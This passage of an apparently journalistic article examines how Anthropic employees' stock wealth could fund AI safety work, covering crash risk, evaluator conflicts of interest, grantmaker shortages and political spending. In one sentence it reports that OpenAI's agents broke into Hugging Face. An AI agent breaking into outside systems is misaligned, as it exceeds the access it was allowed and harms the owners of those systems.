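A crash would differ from the FTX collapse because, as Kaufman pointed out, employees earned their shares legitimately, so no bankruptcy court would try to recover money they had already donated. Grantees would lose future income but keep what they had received.

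Money might also matter less after a crash. If AI shares fall because progress has stalled, dangerous systems are further off and researchers have more time. Developers would probably lay off staff and rent fewer chips, so the remaining safety money would go further. Safety research might then be no worse off than before, even if it lost half of its funding.

This comfort depends on why the price falls. When Anthropic fell below its IPO price in November, investors were worrying about rising interest rates and the cost of data centres, neither of which makes an existing system safer. Anthropic has also warned that open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify, could force it to cut its prices. If cheap and capable open models ruined the company's profits, AI shares would be a bad hedge, because safety funding would shrink just as powerful AI became harder to control.

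Good news for safety can also raise an AI company's share price. On 30 November Anthropic's shares gained almost 16 percent after Dario Amodei announced a six-week delay in training the company's next large model and proposed more government oversight. The company had just joined a major set of stock indices, and an analyst had forecast strong growth, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the delay. The rise is still a reason to doubt that share prices track the speed of AI development closely enough for precise hedging.

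Funders can reduce the risk to grantees without predicting stock prices. A funder can sell enough stock to cover three years of a laboratory's budget and either pay the money at the start or set it aside for the laboratory. The laboratory is then protected if the stock falls, but the funder gives up any later gain on the shares sold. For a research group whose staff would be hard to reassemble after layoffs, the security is probably worth more than that gain.

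### Evaluators paid by shareholders

Much of this money could go to organisations that judge the companies it came from. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood was funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI did not fund the investigation through that grant, but the next round of such grants may depend on AI fortunes. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

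Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that large developers ask independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, led the work on that policy. He acknowledged on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might serve as reviewers.

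A reviewer funded by an AI company's employees can lose money by criticizing the company, even if the reviewer owns no shares in it. Suppose an evaluator has an annual budget of $10 million, $6 million of which comes from Anthropic employees. If a damning report on Anthropic led donors who supply a quarter of that $6 million to stop giving, the evaluator would lose $1.5 million a year, perhaps six salaries. The evaluator would face this risk even if no one at Anthropic made a threat or mentioned the funding.

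Donated shares create a more direct problem. Anthropic pays its match in a class of its own stock, and a nonprofit that kept the stock would have the financial interest that the policy prohibits. The nonprofit could sell as soon as the rules allow, but until then its endowment would lose value if it published something that hurt the company. Evaluators would do better to ask for cash or receive the money through an intermediary that sells the shares first.

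Some critics believe these interests already influence grants. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving does have close ties to Anthropic. Its main donors invested in Anthropic's first round, and Karnofsky used to run Coefficient Giving. But a refusal is weak evidence of its motive, since a funder with no connection to Anthropic might also decide the campaign was unlikely to work.

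The wider worry is that donors whose wealth depends on AI may find some approaches more reasonable because of it. Karnofsky has argued for helping "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Critics call this motivated reasoning. Transformer expects PauseAI and MIRI to receive little of the money from Anthropic stock. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, gave $10 million in 2026 to MIRI, one of the industry's harshest critics. His gift is evidence against the strongest version of this worry, but most of his fortune came from Facebook, so it is weak evidence about people whose wealth is almost all in Anthropic.

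These donors may be better at choosing technical work than most philanthropists, because they see frontier models before the public does and know which safety problems their own teams can't solve. Many showed an interest in giving before the listing made them rich. According to the *Financial Times*, as reported by Spear's, more than 60 current and former employees have signed a pledge to give 10 percent through Giving What We Can. Nearly 30 registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Abe Grindle of the philanthropy organisation Co-Impact thinks this group wants to do as much good as possible, though he sees big risks when people take the approach to extremes.

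Sincerity doesn't remove the bias, because people who joined a company for its safety record will find it hard to believe that the company is the danger. The bias should matter least for research that any laboratory could check and reuse, such as a new way to detect deception in a model, and most for evaluations of Anthropic itself and campaigns that would cost it money. AI money would sensibly go to technical research, while funders with other sources of wealth, including governments, supported evaluators and critics. There may not be enough of those funders. The entanglement extends even to Transformer, whose reporting on this conflict of interest discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's primary funder.

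### Spending it well

Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, could name few technology executives who had managed to give away most of their wealth. He expects AI donors to feel more urgency, because they believe the technology brings extreme danger as well as extraordinary promise. Adam Nash, who heads a company that runs donor-advised funds, expects younger donors to give faster, though he has a commercial interest in their giving.

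The shortage of grantmakers would become severe if safety received $5 billion a year. Manifund counts roughly 140 staff at the main funders, so each would have to handle about $36 million. Keeping the workload at 2026's level of $13 million per person would take about 380 people. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff describe closing an open call for proposals so that they could spend more time looking for people to fill neglected gaps. Such searches take far more staff time per dollar granted, so the most useful grants may also be the slowest to make.

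Several organisations are competing to advise new donors. Coefficient Giving offers funds open to anyone with more than $250,000 a year to give, and Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project provide similar services. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal-welfare nonprofit, thinks relationships with advisers may matter more to charities than relationships with donors. If hundreds of employees follow a handful of advisers, the field will have many more donors but hardly any more independent opinions about what deserves funding.

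Ransohoff proposes creating thousands of philanthropic startups to use the money. Others in philanthropy would prefer closer relations between existing charities and technology donors. New organisations could spend the money sooner, but they have no past results to judge, and a donor in a hurry may fund the most confident founder instead of the most able.

Employees can also spend their money on politics, where Leicht fears a backlash. Anthropic itself has donated to Public First Action, separately from its Public Benefit Fund. The group is to work with both parties on transparency rules and chip export controls, and to oppose overriding state AI laws unless stronger federal ones replace them. Anthropic says these policies would bring companies like itself more scrutiny, but opponents can still describe the donation as a developer paying for the laws it prefers.

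Leicht gives an example of what can go wrong when one group of advocates gets most of the support. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a draft bill that would turn the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into enforceable federal law, in exchange for overriding many other state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht acknowledges that he liked the draft and that waiting for a better bill could be a reasonable strategy. But he worries that politicians who care about safety will learn to avoid the subject if every unorthodox proposal brings an advertising campaign against them.

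His remedy, funding a wider range of groups, would also ease some of the suspicion about AI money, because rival groups would criticise each other in public. It would not satisfy people who object to the source of the money. In their view, an industry that funds both sides of an argument about its own regulation has still bought more influence than anyone else.
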